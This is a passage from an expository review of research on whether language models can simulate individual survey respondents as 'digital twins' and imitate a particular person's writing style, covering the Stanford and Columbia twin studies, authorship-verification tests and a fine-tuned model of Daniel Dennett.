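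Rankings can also be right when the percentages are wrong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test whose predictions were registered before the human results were seen. The model's ranking of questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one. The correlation was 0.88 for differences between jurisdictions but only 0.08 for differences between ideological groups, where the model got the direction right on 52% of questions, about the same as chance. A model that predicts one kind of group difference well may therefore predict another badly.

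In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), simulated people did best on questions on which people mostly agree, and for participants whose answers followed a common pattern. This limits their value, since researchers often run surveys to learn about disagreements and unusual people.

Real answers from the group also help. Miller reports that Nicole Meister and colleagues got more accurate distributions of answers by telling the model how a group had answered a related question, such as giving it the group's answers about drunk driving before asking whether drinking is moral. Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses real answers to correct the model's. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large population supports a policy. Researchers then survey 500 of these people and find that 61% support it, while the model predicted 72% for the same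 500. They subtract this 11-point error from the original 70% and get 59%.

How much this adds to the survey depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. Even with unlimited predictions, a model that explains 4% of the variance makes 500 real answers only about as informative as 520. If the model explained 72%, as people's traits did for the 2012 vote, the 500 answers would be as informative as nearly 1,800.

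## Does detailed information about a person make a model answer as that person would?

A phrase like "a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio" fits thousands of people. The transcript of a two-hour conversation about one such woman's life easily supplies the roughly 33 bits needed to identify her among everyone alive. If a model reads the transcript and still answers a question differently than she does, the transcript probably contains too little about the topic, the model uses the information badly, or she doesn't always give the same answer herself.

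A digital twin is a model that has extensive data about a real person and responds as that person. Groups at Stanford and Columbia have each compared more than a thousand people with their digital twins. The Stanford group found the results encouraging, but the Columbia group described the twins as distorted reflections, like those in a funhouse mirror.

### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for the Stanford study reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, using a script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States. The script first asks for the person's life story, then covers work, health, politics, religion and money. A language model added about 82 follow-up questions per interview.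 The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

Participants then answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers made each twin by putting the person's transcript in a prompt and instructing the model to imitate that person.

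The first version of the study appeared in November 2024 and used GPT-4o. The twins chose the same survey answers as the people they modelled 68.85% of the time. Those people repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Twins given only a few demographic facts scored 0.71.

Some of the survey's questions were almost the same as ones in the interview. Both asked, for example, whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. Park and colleagues have since dropped 27 such questions and now score the other 150. They have also built twins from participants' survey answers, leaving out the questions the twin has to answer. In the April 2026 revision, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues reported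 normalised accuracies of 83% with interviews, 82% with surveys, 86% with both and 74% with demographics. (The next revision puts the last figure at 71% for GPT-4o.)

The November 2026 revision repeats the study with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the percentage of survey answers that matched, before normalising.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2 | 60.4 |
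| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| Survey answers | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| Interview | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3 | 72.8 |

When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, their answers matched their original ones 79.5% of the time. Guessing the sample's most common answer to each question for every participant would match 59.3% of the time.

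That last figure changes how the normalised scores look. Dividing 59.3 by 79.5 gives 75%, so a normalised accuracy of 71% or 74% for demographic twins is no better than ignoring the person altogether. (The rule has a small advantage, because it uses the participants' own answers to find the most common one. The most common answers in the public 2022 survey matched 56.3%, on the 132 questions that allowed the comparison.)

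A more informative scale sets 0 at the score for always giving the most common answer and 100 at people's own consistency. On this scale, Opus 5.5 scores 2 with a short self-description, 5 with demographics, 50 with an interview, and 67 with an interview and survey answers. Detailed information therefore helps far more than a short self-description.

The newer model, Opus 5.5, did better than GPT-4o with every type of prompt, by 4.1 points on average. Its gain was only 0.2 points larger with the fullest prompt than with demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement seems to come from better general knowledge of people rather than noticeably better use of the details about an individual.

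### How consistent are people?

How consistently people repeat their own answers depends heavily on the question. When Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, the participants repeated 88% of their yes-or-no answers on the survey but only 72% of their answers on ordered scales. On the personality questionnaire, they chose the same option 57% of the time. A twin that matched someone on 57% of the personality items would therefore do as well as people do at repeating their own answers.

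However, a model can match someone's answers more often than she repeats them herself. As with B and "the food", always giving her most common answer can produce more matches than a perfect imitation would. Similarly, on the survey question about having a supervisor at work, GPT-4o's interview twins matched 83% of the participants' first answers, while the participants themselves repeated only about 79%.

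Two weeks is also short enough for people to remember what they said. The survey's researchers have estimated how reliable each question is by interviewing the same people at two-year intervals. Park and colleagues' two-week correlations were higher than those estimates for 108 of the 131 questions they could compare, so the benchmark is quite demanding.

The Opus 5.5 twins don't reproduce this inconsistency. When Park and colleagues ran 200 of the fullest twins twice, the two runs gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the humans. Each run is close to a fixed best guess and not a fresh draw from the person's own distribution. (GPT-4o's interview twins were about as inconsistent as people, at 79%, but that doesn't mean they wavered over the same questions.)

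Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 state the probability of each possible answer for the same 200 people. They scored these forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the sample's overall split for everyone and 1 is perfect. The forecasts scored 0.03 when the model had demographics, 0.21 when it had an interview and 0.28 when it had both an interview and survey answers. The probabilities were well calibrated in all three cases, so the extra information made the forecasts more specific to the person without making them overconfident.

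### What a model learns from an interview

Sometimes the answer is already in the transcript. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the interviews and judged that they stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and implied it for another 31%. One participant had been on disability benefits "for about 17 years", so presumably had no supervisor. Another distrusted banks and used credit unions, which suggests an answer to the question about confidence in banks.

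Other inferences had weaker support. The model inferred a participant's view of the death penalty from a remark about being very liberal on almost everything. Such an inference will often be right, but people's opinions don't follow their ideology that closely. Across 92 questions about political and social attitudes, the average correlation between answers and ideology was 0.26 for participants, 0.43 for the interview twins and 0.57 for the demographic twins.

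The interviews contained or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and voting. As we would expect, interviews worked better than survey answers for facts, by 4.4 points, but worse for most attitudes. Twins given both did best in every part of the survey. Even when the transcript neither contained nor implied the answer, the interview twins were about five points more accurate than the demographic ones, and Park and colleagues can't yet fully explain why.

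The interviews contained almost nothing that helped predict choices in the economic games, in which players decide how much money to share with a stranger or put into a common pot. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the fullest twins, 0.27 for the demographic twins, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21.

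Longer interviews bring diminishing returns. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 1,300 words from the participant, preserved about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. GPT-4o depended more on the full text in the 2024 version, where the same cut lowered normalised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.79. Replacing the transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy by less than a point.

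By contrast, adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy by more than three points. A different kind of information seems to improve accuracy more than another hour of interviewing.

### The Columbia mega-study

The Columbia twins come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected from more than 2,000 Americans. Participants answered over 500 questions in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, common biases and prices.

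In the dataset's first test, twins answered held-out questions with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the participants' own test-retest accuracy. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that nobody had compared these twins with twins given only demographic information. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and the test used well-known experiments whose results may have been in the model's training text.

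Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods, privacy and sharing news. They preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning they published what they would measure before measuring it. A total of 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each person's twin, usually GPT-4.1 with all 500-odd answers in its prompt, then answered the same questions.

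They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the human's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers across participants, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

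| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Even random answers score fairly high on this measure, because two random points on a scale are on average only a third of its length apart. A model given no information about the person scored much higher than random answers. Adding hundreds of the person's own answers raised accuracy by only 0.014, and the advantage over giving the model demographics was too small to distinguish from chance.

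The correlation did improve, but 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. (The generic model's correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, so the model's answers varied with the version.)

The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They typically differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging all the twins therefore estimates the human average about as well as asking ten people.

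To see whether a different set-up would do better, the researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. None beat GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which had a correlation of 0.232. The researchers also condensed each person's data from about 128,000 characters to 13,000 by replacing long lists of answers with test scores and percentile ranks. The short version worked about as well as the long one. Park and colleagues found much the same with shortened interviews.

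### Accuracy, and two kinds of correlation

In their 2024 version, Park and colleagues reported correlations much higher than 0.197. Much of the difference arises because they compared each person's answers to several questions with the twin's answers, whereas Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared many people's answers with those of their twins.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Three people rate how well three statements describe them, from 1 to 7.

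| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am kind to my friends | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I like trying new food | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| I enjoy public speaking | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a model has no information about any of them and predicts the averages, 6, 4 and 2, for everyone. Its predictions correlate at 0.94 with Ana's answers, 0.94 with Ben's and 1 with Cleo's. The averages reflect only that people generally call themselves kind and dislike public speaking, but that is enough for a nearly perfect score.

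For each statement, the model gives all three people the same rating, so its ratings don't show who is kinder or who enjoys speeches more. The correlation is undefined when one set of numbers doesn't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. The same predictions still score 0.89 on their measure of accuracy, because they are off by only two-thirds of a point on average.

Twins' answers can also reflect the differences between people better without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. For one outcome the study measured about lack of control, the extra data raised the correlation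 from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The revised Stanford study now reports both kinds of correlation for the economic games, and they rank the prompts in opposite orders.

| Correlation in the economic games | Demographics | Interview and survey | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across one person's five choices | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Across people within one game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

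On the first measure, a model does well by predicting larger amounts for the games that usually bring them, and the demographic prompt appears to work better. On the second, the fuller prompt does better but still performs very poorly. Participants' choices correlated at only 0.44 with their choices two weeks later, which limits how well any twin could do.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because the Stanford twins also did well on the survey in comparisons across people. For questions with ordered answers, the correlation was 0.64 for twins given an interview and survey answers, and 0.76 for the participants' own retest. These estimates adjust for the coarseness of the answer options, which tends to make them higher than plain correlations. Peng and colleagues' average was less than a third of the Stanford twins' 0.64.

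The more important difference is probably how close the information in the prompt was to the questions. The General Social Survey has seven questions about whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances. Park and colleagues asked at most four questions at a time and removed only those from the prompt, so when a twin answered one of the seven, its prompt still contained its human's answers to at least three others. Columbia's twins had to use data that consisted largely of personality tests to predict, for instance, how someone would feel about an algorithm screening job applications.

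Peng and colleagues also tested how much could be predicted from their data. For 106 of the outcomes, they trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, on some participants' data and answers to the question, then had it predict everyone else's answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, achieved about the same correlation as XGBoost trained on 180 people. A better language model might therefore improve on 0.2, but large gains from this information seem unlikely.

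### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sorted the twins' errors into five types. Park and colleagues then looked for the same errors in their own twins, with mostly better results.

| Distortion | Columbia's twins | Stanford's twins with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | Spread was 87% of people's, against 70% with demographics |
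| Stereotyping | Closer to demographic twins (0.132) than to their humans (0.252) | Agreed with their humans on 73% of answers and with demographic predictions on 69% |
| Unequal accuracy | Better for educated, richer and politically moderate people | Education gap of 2.7 points, against 6.9 with demographics |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and more favourable to technology | Almost no partisan lean, but still a little more trusting than people |
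| Hyper-rationality | Too knowledgeable and too logical | No improvement over demographics in the games |

Peng and colleagues also report, as evidence of too little individuality, that the full twins' answers differed from the generic model's by 0.175 of the scale on average and from their humans' by 0.252. They say a good twin should be closer to its human. But whether it can be depends on how predictable people are. If the best possible prediction has a correlation of 0.29 with people's answers, it will typically be 0.29 standard deviations from the average answer and √(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96 from the person's. Even the best guess will then look generic, like the best guesses from a short description.

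When the prompt contains more relevant information, the model's answers instead agree more with the person's than with a generic model's. The Stanford twins with the fullest prompts agreed with their humans on 73% of survey answers and with a generic Opus 5.5 on 64%. When a twin's answer differed from the generic one, it matched the human's 67% of the time.

Some of the unequal accuracy also comes from people's own inconsistency rather than from the model. When retested after two weeks, participants without a high school degree changed their answers more than others did. Consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, slightly more than the accuracy of the twins given the most information.

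The ideological biases had no single political direction. Columbia's twins were more likely than the people they were modeled on to say that people are fair and to accept algorithmic hiring, and they reported using Netflix and TikTok less. But they marked down ideas that came from humans when rating creativity. Peng and colleagues suspect that such biases come from the underlying model's training text, its post-training or its system prompt.

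Hyper-rationality is clearest on questions with a right answer. The twins tended to answer correctly where the people they were modelled on didn't, such as on questions about fees and surcharges. They also showed a strong default effect (people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a classic study but none in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic study, so testing twins only on famous experiments will make them look more like people than they are.

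The term fits the economic games less well. In the trust game, a player sends money to a stranger, the researchers triple it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Park and colleagues' participants would have earned the most by sending everything, and on average they sent 68% of their money. The twins given the most information sent 52%, while a model given no information about the person sent 50%. This looks more like a generic tendency to split money evenly than excessive rationality.

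Distortions like these can mislead someone planning an experiment. In one of the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, people's choices differed modestly between the two versions of the task. All 513 demographic twins in one condition chose the option of interest, but only 1 of 539 did in the other. Across the five experiments, demographic twins typically exaggerated effects about eightfold, and twins with an interview and survey answers about fivefold. In the four experiments with clear effects, a researcher who relied on the interview twins would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, although the human results imply that 21 to 145 are needed.

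### Training on people's answers

So far, the information about a person has all been in the prompt. Developers can also train a model on many people's answers, as Suh and colleagues did for groups.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on participants it hadn't seen. Before training, the model matched 69.0% of answers when the prompt contained a participant's interview and survey answers. After training, it matched 75.2%, which was 2.5 percentage points more than Opus 5.5 matched when prompted. That is a score of 79 on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer and 100 is how consistently people repeat their own answers.

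The improvement also depended on the personal information. When the researchers trained the same model with only demographics, it reached 62.2%, having learned what people typically answer but not how individuals differ.

Training also brought the twins' answers closer to people's as a group. Their spread rose to 90% of the human spread, and the median exaggeration of experimental effects disappeared. This is partly an artifact of taking the median of five values, since the model doubled the effect in one experiment and produced no effect in another. In the economic games, the trained model's average error of 0.24 was smaller than any prompted twin's, but only because it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

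Unlike Opus 5.5, this model had seen other people's answers to the test questions, which gave it an advantage. Getting such answers for a 150-question survey means first asking hundreds of people all 150 questions. Decision trees with the same advantage, trained on survey answers and demographics, scored 72.6%, about the same as the prompted Opus 5.5. When trained on only 200 people's answers, the trees scored 69.8%, about the same as Opus 5.5 with an interview.

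The evidence that training helps is weaker for new questions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500, and it did no better in the mega-study than the best version without fine-tuning. They also built twins on Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama trained to predict human behaviour across many psychology experiments, and these did worse than the GPT twins. Peng and colleagues caution that the older Llama model or the way they formatted the questions may explain this result. Training beats prompting on questions that were in the training data, but neither group has shown that it does on new ones.

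### The builders' case and the critics' case

People who build digital twins value them because one interview can serve many purposes. A program like XGBoost needs new human answers for every new question, whereas a twin can answer immediately. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, which is expensive for one question but cheap if the twin answers a thousand. They recommend using twins to try out questions and study designs before collecting human data, but say their findings don't establish that twins can replace people.

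Supporters also argue that the technique is young. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, say that most studies have used only a small fraction of the methods that can make simulations more accurate. For example, they suggest having the model predict the person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person.

Interviews may also make simulations fairer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park says that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models generalise about race less often. With GPT-4o, accuracy differed less between racial groups for interview twins (2.2 points) than for demographic twins (3.4). With Opus 5.5 it differed more (3.6 points against 1.8), although the participants' own consistency differed by about as much. The benefit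 may therefore depend on the model.

Peng and colleagues object mainly to how quickly companies are putting twins to use. They mention Simile, a start-up that is based on the Stanford work and has raised $100 million. Three of the Stanford researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile. They state that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards. A customer who sees a twin built from hundreds of facts about a real person may easily assume that it answers as that person would. Peng and colleagues call this an "illusion of personalization". They asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict results in five of the studies. The predictions were less accurate for the twins than for the humans, so expert judgement is a poor safeguard.

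They also complained that outsiders couldn't check how much the Stanford interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since published their list of overlapping questions and let academic researchers apply for the survey answers and the twins' responses. The interviews remain private because it is hard to make someone's life story anonymous. The Columbia data are public, apart from the details needed to contact the participants again.

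The two groups disagree mainly about what to compare the evidence with, and less about the evidence itself. For example, a twin has a reasonable chance of correctly predicting what B thinks of a proposed tram line in her town if the prompt contains her views on buses, parking and local taxes. If the prompt instead contains five hundred of her answers to personality and reasoning tests, the twin will probably do little better than one given only her age, her income and how she votes.

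## Do samples of a person's writing make a model write like that person?

Suppose a digital twin correctly predicts that B opposes the tram line. A letter it writes to the council for her may argue her case but sound nothing like her. Answering a survey question means picking one option from a short list, but writing a letter takes hundreds of small choices about words, punctuation and what to leave out. Few people could describe their own habits well enough for a prompt, so the obvious approach is to paste in some old letters and ask for another in the same style.

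### How researchers score an imitation

B could have written many different letters about the tram, so comparing the model's letter word by word with one of hers wouldn't help much. Researchers mostly borrow methods from the study of disputed authorship instead.

Authorship attribution is one way to test whether a model has imitated someone's writing. A program learns from texts by everyone on a list, then picks the likeliest author of a new text. If it picks the person being imitated as the author of a letter the model wrote, the imitation counts as a success. But because the program has to pick somebody, it will pick her even when the letter is quite unlike hers, as long as it is even less like everyone else's. It may attribute a letter about dogs to her only because nobody else on the list wrote about dogs.

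In authorship verification, a program decides whether the same person wrote two texts. It can therefore reject a letter that doesn't resemble any of the samples it is compared with, but it can also make mistakes when the texts share a topic.

Many verification programs convert each text into a style embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts by the same writer. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings are is the cosine distance,

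distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Imagine an embedding with just two numbers, the exclamation marks and semicolons per thousand words. If B's letter has 8 and 6 and her sister's has 6 and 8, the distance is 1 − (48 + 48) ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.04. A letter with no exclamation marks and 10 semicolons is 0.4 away from B's. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and it is hard to tell what each one represents. A small distance may come from copied phrases as easily as from a similar style.

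An imitator can use semicolons as often as the original writer and still use them differently. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that hers had a different grammatical function.

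Human judges can notice a joke that the person would never make, but they may also favour qualities that don't make the writing sound more like that person. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked judges to explain their choices between pairs of literary excerpts. Ordinary readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A reader who values clarity might prefer a clear letter to one that sounds like B.

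These measures can disagree badly about the same texts. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had an open model with 32 billion weights imitate 50 bloggers from neutral summaries of their posts. Some prompts also included the blogger's posts or a description of their style. Similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) averaged 0.76 between sets of real posts by the same blogger and 0.63 between sets by different bloggers. The imitations scored only 0.48 to 0.51 against their targets, so they were less like the target than another blogger's posts were on average.

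The samples did change how the model wrote. When Sawant compared the imitations with one another, those of the same blogger were more alike than those of different bloggers about 92% of the time. The model wrote differently for each person but always stayed close to its own style, which an attribution program could easily miss if it looked only at the differences between imitations.

Sawant also used a second language model as a judge. It accepted only 30% of the real blogger's new posts as genuine, compared with 36% of the imitations from the most successful kind of prompt. In another test, the judge listed five of each blogger's traits and looked for them in new texts. It found 54% of the traits in imitations based on a style description, but only 43% in the blogger's own posts. The style description came from a similar request to list someone's traits, which gave the imitations an advantage.

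The prompt can also reveal information about the author. When it included the first sentence of the real post, the judge accepted 50% of the texts from a model that had no other information about the author, compared with 22% when the prompt contained a neutral summary instead.

### Journalists, office workers and bloggers

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests on ordinary people. They used texts by 400 people: 50 journalists, 150 people who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 100 forum users and 100 bloggers. For each of about 40,000 real texts, they gave a model a summary of the text and five other texts by the same person, chosen at random, and asked it to write the text in that person's style. They tested six models, and also gave four of them the summaries alone to see what the samples added.

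The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash as percentages. Attribution counts as correct if the right author was among the five the program ranked most likely. Verification compares each imitation with the real text its summary was based on.

| Measure and text | News | Emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, the person's own texts | 94.9 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |
| Attribution, imitations with five samples | 92.2 | 59.6 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
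| Attribution, imitations with no samples | 87.7 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Verified as the same author, five samples | 97.4 | 96.4 | 65.9 | 21.3 |
| Verified as the same author, no samples | 93.9 | 86.0 | 53.3 | 10.4 |

The samples raised correct attribution by only about 4 points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 16 for forum posts and 25 for blogs. Even when the model had seen none of a journalist's articles, the program attributed the model's article to that journalist 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain such results largely by topic, since each journalist tends to cover the same subjects.

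Models may not be much better at imitating journalists than bloggers. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing, and the scores with samples fit that pattern. But for news, models got most of their score from the summary alone, so the test provides little evidence about whether they picked up a journalist's style.

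Wang and colleagues also found that using ten samples instead of two hardly changed the results. On a smaller set of texts, when they chose samples on the same topic as the text to be written, average attribution for emails across three models fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that samples on one topic show less of the range of a person's writing.

An automatic detector also classed most of the imitations as machine-written. It classed 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human, but no more than 21% of Gemini's other texts and under 1% of GPT-4o's news, forum posts and blogs. Wang and colleagues warn that the detector may be better at spotting GPT models. They used no human judges, so we don't know whether the imitations would fool people who know the writers. Zeng and Nini likewise found that GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets didn't reproduce people's individual habits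 well enough to pass established verification methods.

### A hundred consistent reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models on an easier task. They started with Amazon reviews by 2,144 people and used an embedding to measure the distance between pairs of reviews. The average distance was 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for two by different people. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two kinds of pair, so they counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the person's real reviews was below that.

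They then picked the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently. Each person's chosen reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had it write a review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product.

The simpler of the two prompts told the model to learn the writing style and write a new review. The detailed one described the model as an expert mimic and told it to match the person's sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone without copying sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews, with two sets of samples for each reviewer. Each cell below gives the simpler prompt's result first.

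| Model | Average distance | Below the threshold (%) | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29 / 36 | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2 / 3 | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3 / 0 | 38 / 2 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro was about as far from its target as one reviewer is from another, or further. As with Sawant's bloggers, the models had recognisable voices of their own. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could tell whether a person or a model had written a review, and which of the six models it was, about 87% of the time.

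The detailed prompt made little difference. It brought four of the models at most 0.016 closer to their targets, left GPT 5.2 about where it was, and moved Grok 4.1 Fast 0.085 further away. Claude Opus 4.5 would have had to come about 0.12 closer to reach the threshold on average. The detailed prompt also changed both the guidance on style and the ban on copying, so the experiment can't show their separate effects.

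Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that person's own reviews were more alike. An unusual style made no reliable difference. These 100 reviewers were the most consistent of more than 2,000, so the models would probably have done worse with the rest. Gupta and Ishihara ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Why copying is not imitation

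Gemini 3 Pro's lead looks much less impressive given how much it copied from the samples, as shown in the last column of the table. The 200 reviews it wrote with the simple prompt contained 743 sentences taken exactly from the samples, or nearly four per review. It often copied other sentences with a few words changed. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

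Gupta and Ishihara measured such near-copies with the Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. The reviewer's sentence has seven sequences and Gemini's has eight. They share five, so there are ten distinct sequences and the score is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara found the highest score of any pair of sentences. These highest scores averaged above 0.9 for Gemini, so it typically reproduced at least one sentence almost word for word.

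Copying B's letters would give a distance of zero on this test, but it wouldn't produce a letter to the council about a tram line if she had never written about one. To imitate her, a model has to work out from her letters what she would write in a situation they don't cover. A copied sentence doesn't show that the model has done this, and it may be false in its new setting, as a reviewer's complaint about an oven might be in a review of a blender.

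But people repeat themselves too. Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's reviews with the other three and found 58 sentences that matched exactly, with an average highest Jaccard score of 0.33. Most of the models repeated less than that. If a reviewer ends every review with the same recommendation, a good imitation should probably end with it too, and a strict ban on copying phrases would prevent that. Gemini's reviews can be recognized as imitations because they repeated far more than the reviewers did.

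The ban hardly affected Gemini, which still copied 690 sentences. It worked much better on GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, but neither produced a successful imitation with the detailed prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 copied less than the reviewers did and still got a few reviews below the threshold, which is better evidence of imitation than Gemini's higher score. Gupta and Ishihara don't report how close Gemini's reviews would have been without the copied sentences, so Gemini may have done some real imitation as well as copying.

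### Choosing a reply and writing one

A model may be able to recognise a person's reply without being able to write one like it. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on the same material in *TwinVoice*. They gave models the past messages of a user of a Chinese microblog or the chat service Telegram, or the earlier lines of a character in a novel. The model then either picked out of four options the person's real reply to a new message, or wrote a reply itself. GPT-5 judged whether each reply the model wrote fitted the person better than the three wrong options did.

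Averaged over the three kinds of text, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply 76.2% of the time, but its own replies won 47.9% of the time. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 71.2% and 48.5%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 also rated from 1 to 5 how closely each written reply matched the real one in opinion, logic and style, and no model averaged more than 2.13.

The models did best at reproducing people's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching their tone and recalling facts from earlier messages.

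Claude Sonnet 4 also picked the right reply much more often for characters in novels (90%) than for microblog users (54%). The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so the models may have been trained on them. The wrong options were also probably easier to rule out for the novels, because language models wrote them, while those for the microblog were real replies by other users.

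The microblog task is hard for people too. On 50 of its questions, three human annotators averaged 64% and GPT-5 got 60%. Strangers who have read 15 of someone's posts often can't tell which reply that person wrote, so models may fail some questions because the posts don't contain enough evidence.

### Training on an author's works

A published author leaves much more writing than 15 posts, and developers can use it to change the model's weights instead of putting samples in the prompt. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones.

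The 425 participants had to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ordinary participants did little better than that, readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time, and 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. The researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%.

This was an impressive result for a model from 2020, and the test was demanding because the imitations were compared with Dennett's own answers. But fooling an expert about half the time doesn't show that the model gave the answers Dennett would have given. A philosopher could have written any of several plausible paragraphs on free will, and readers judged only whether each one sounded like Dennett.

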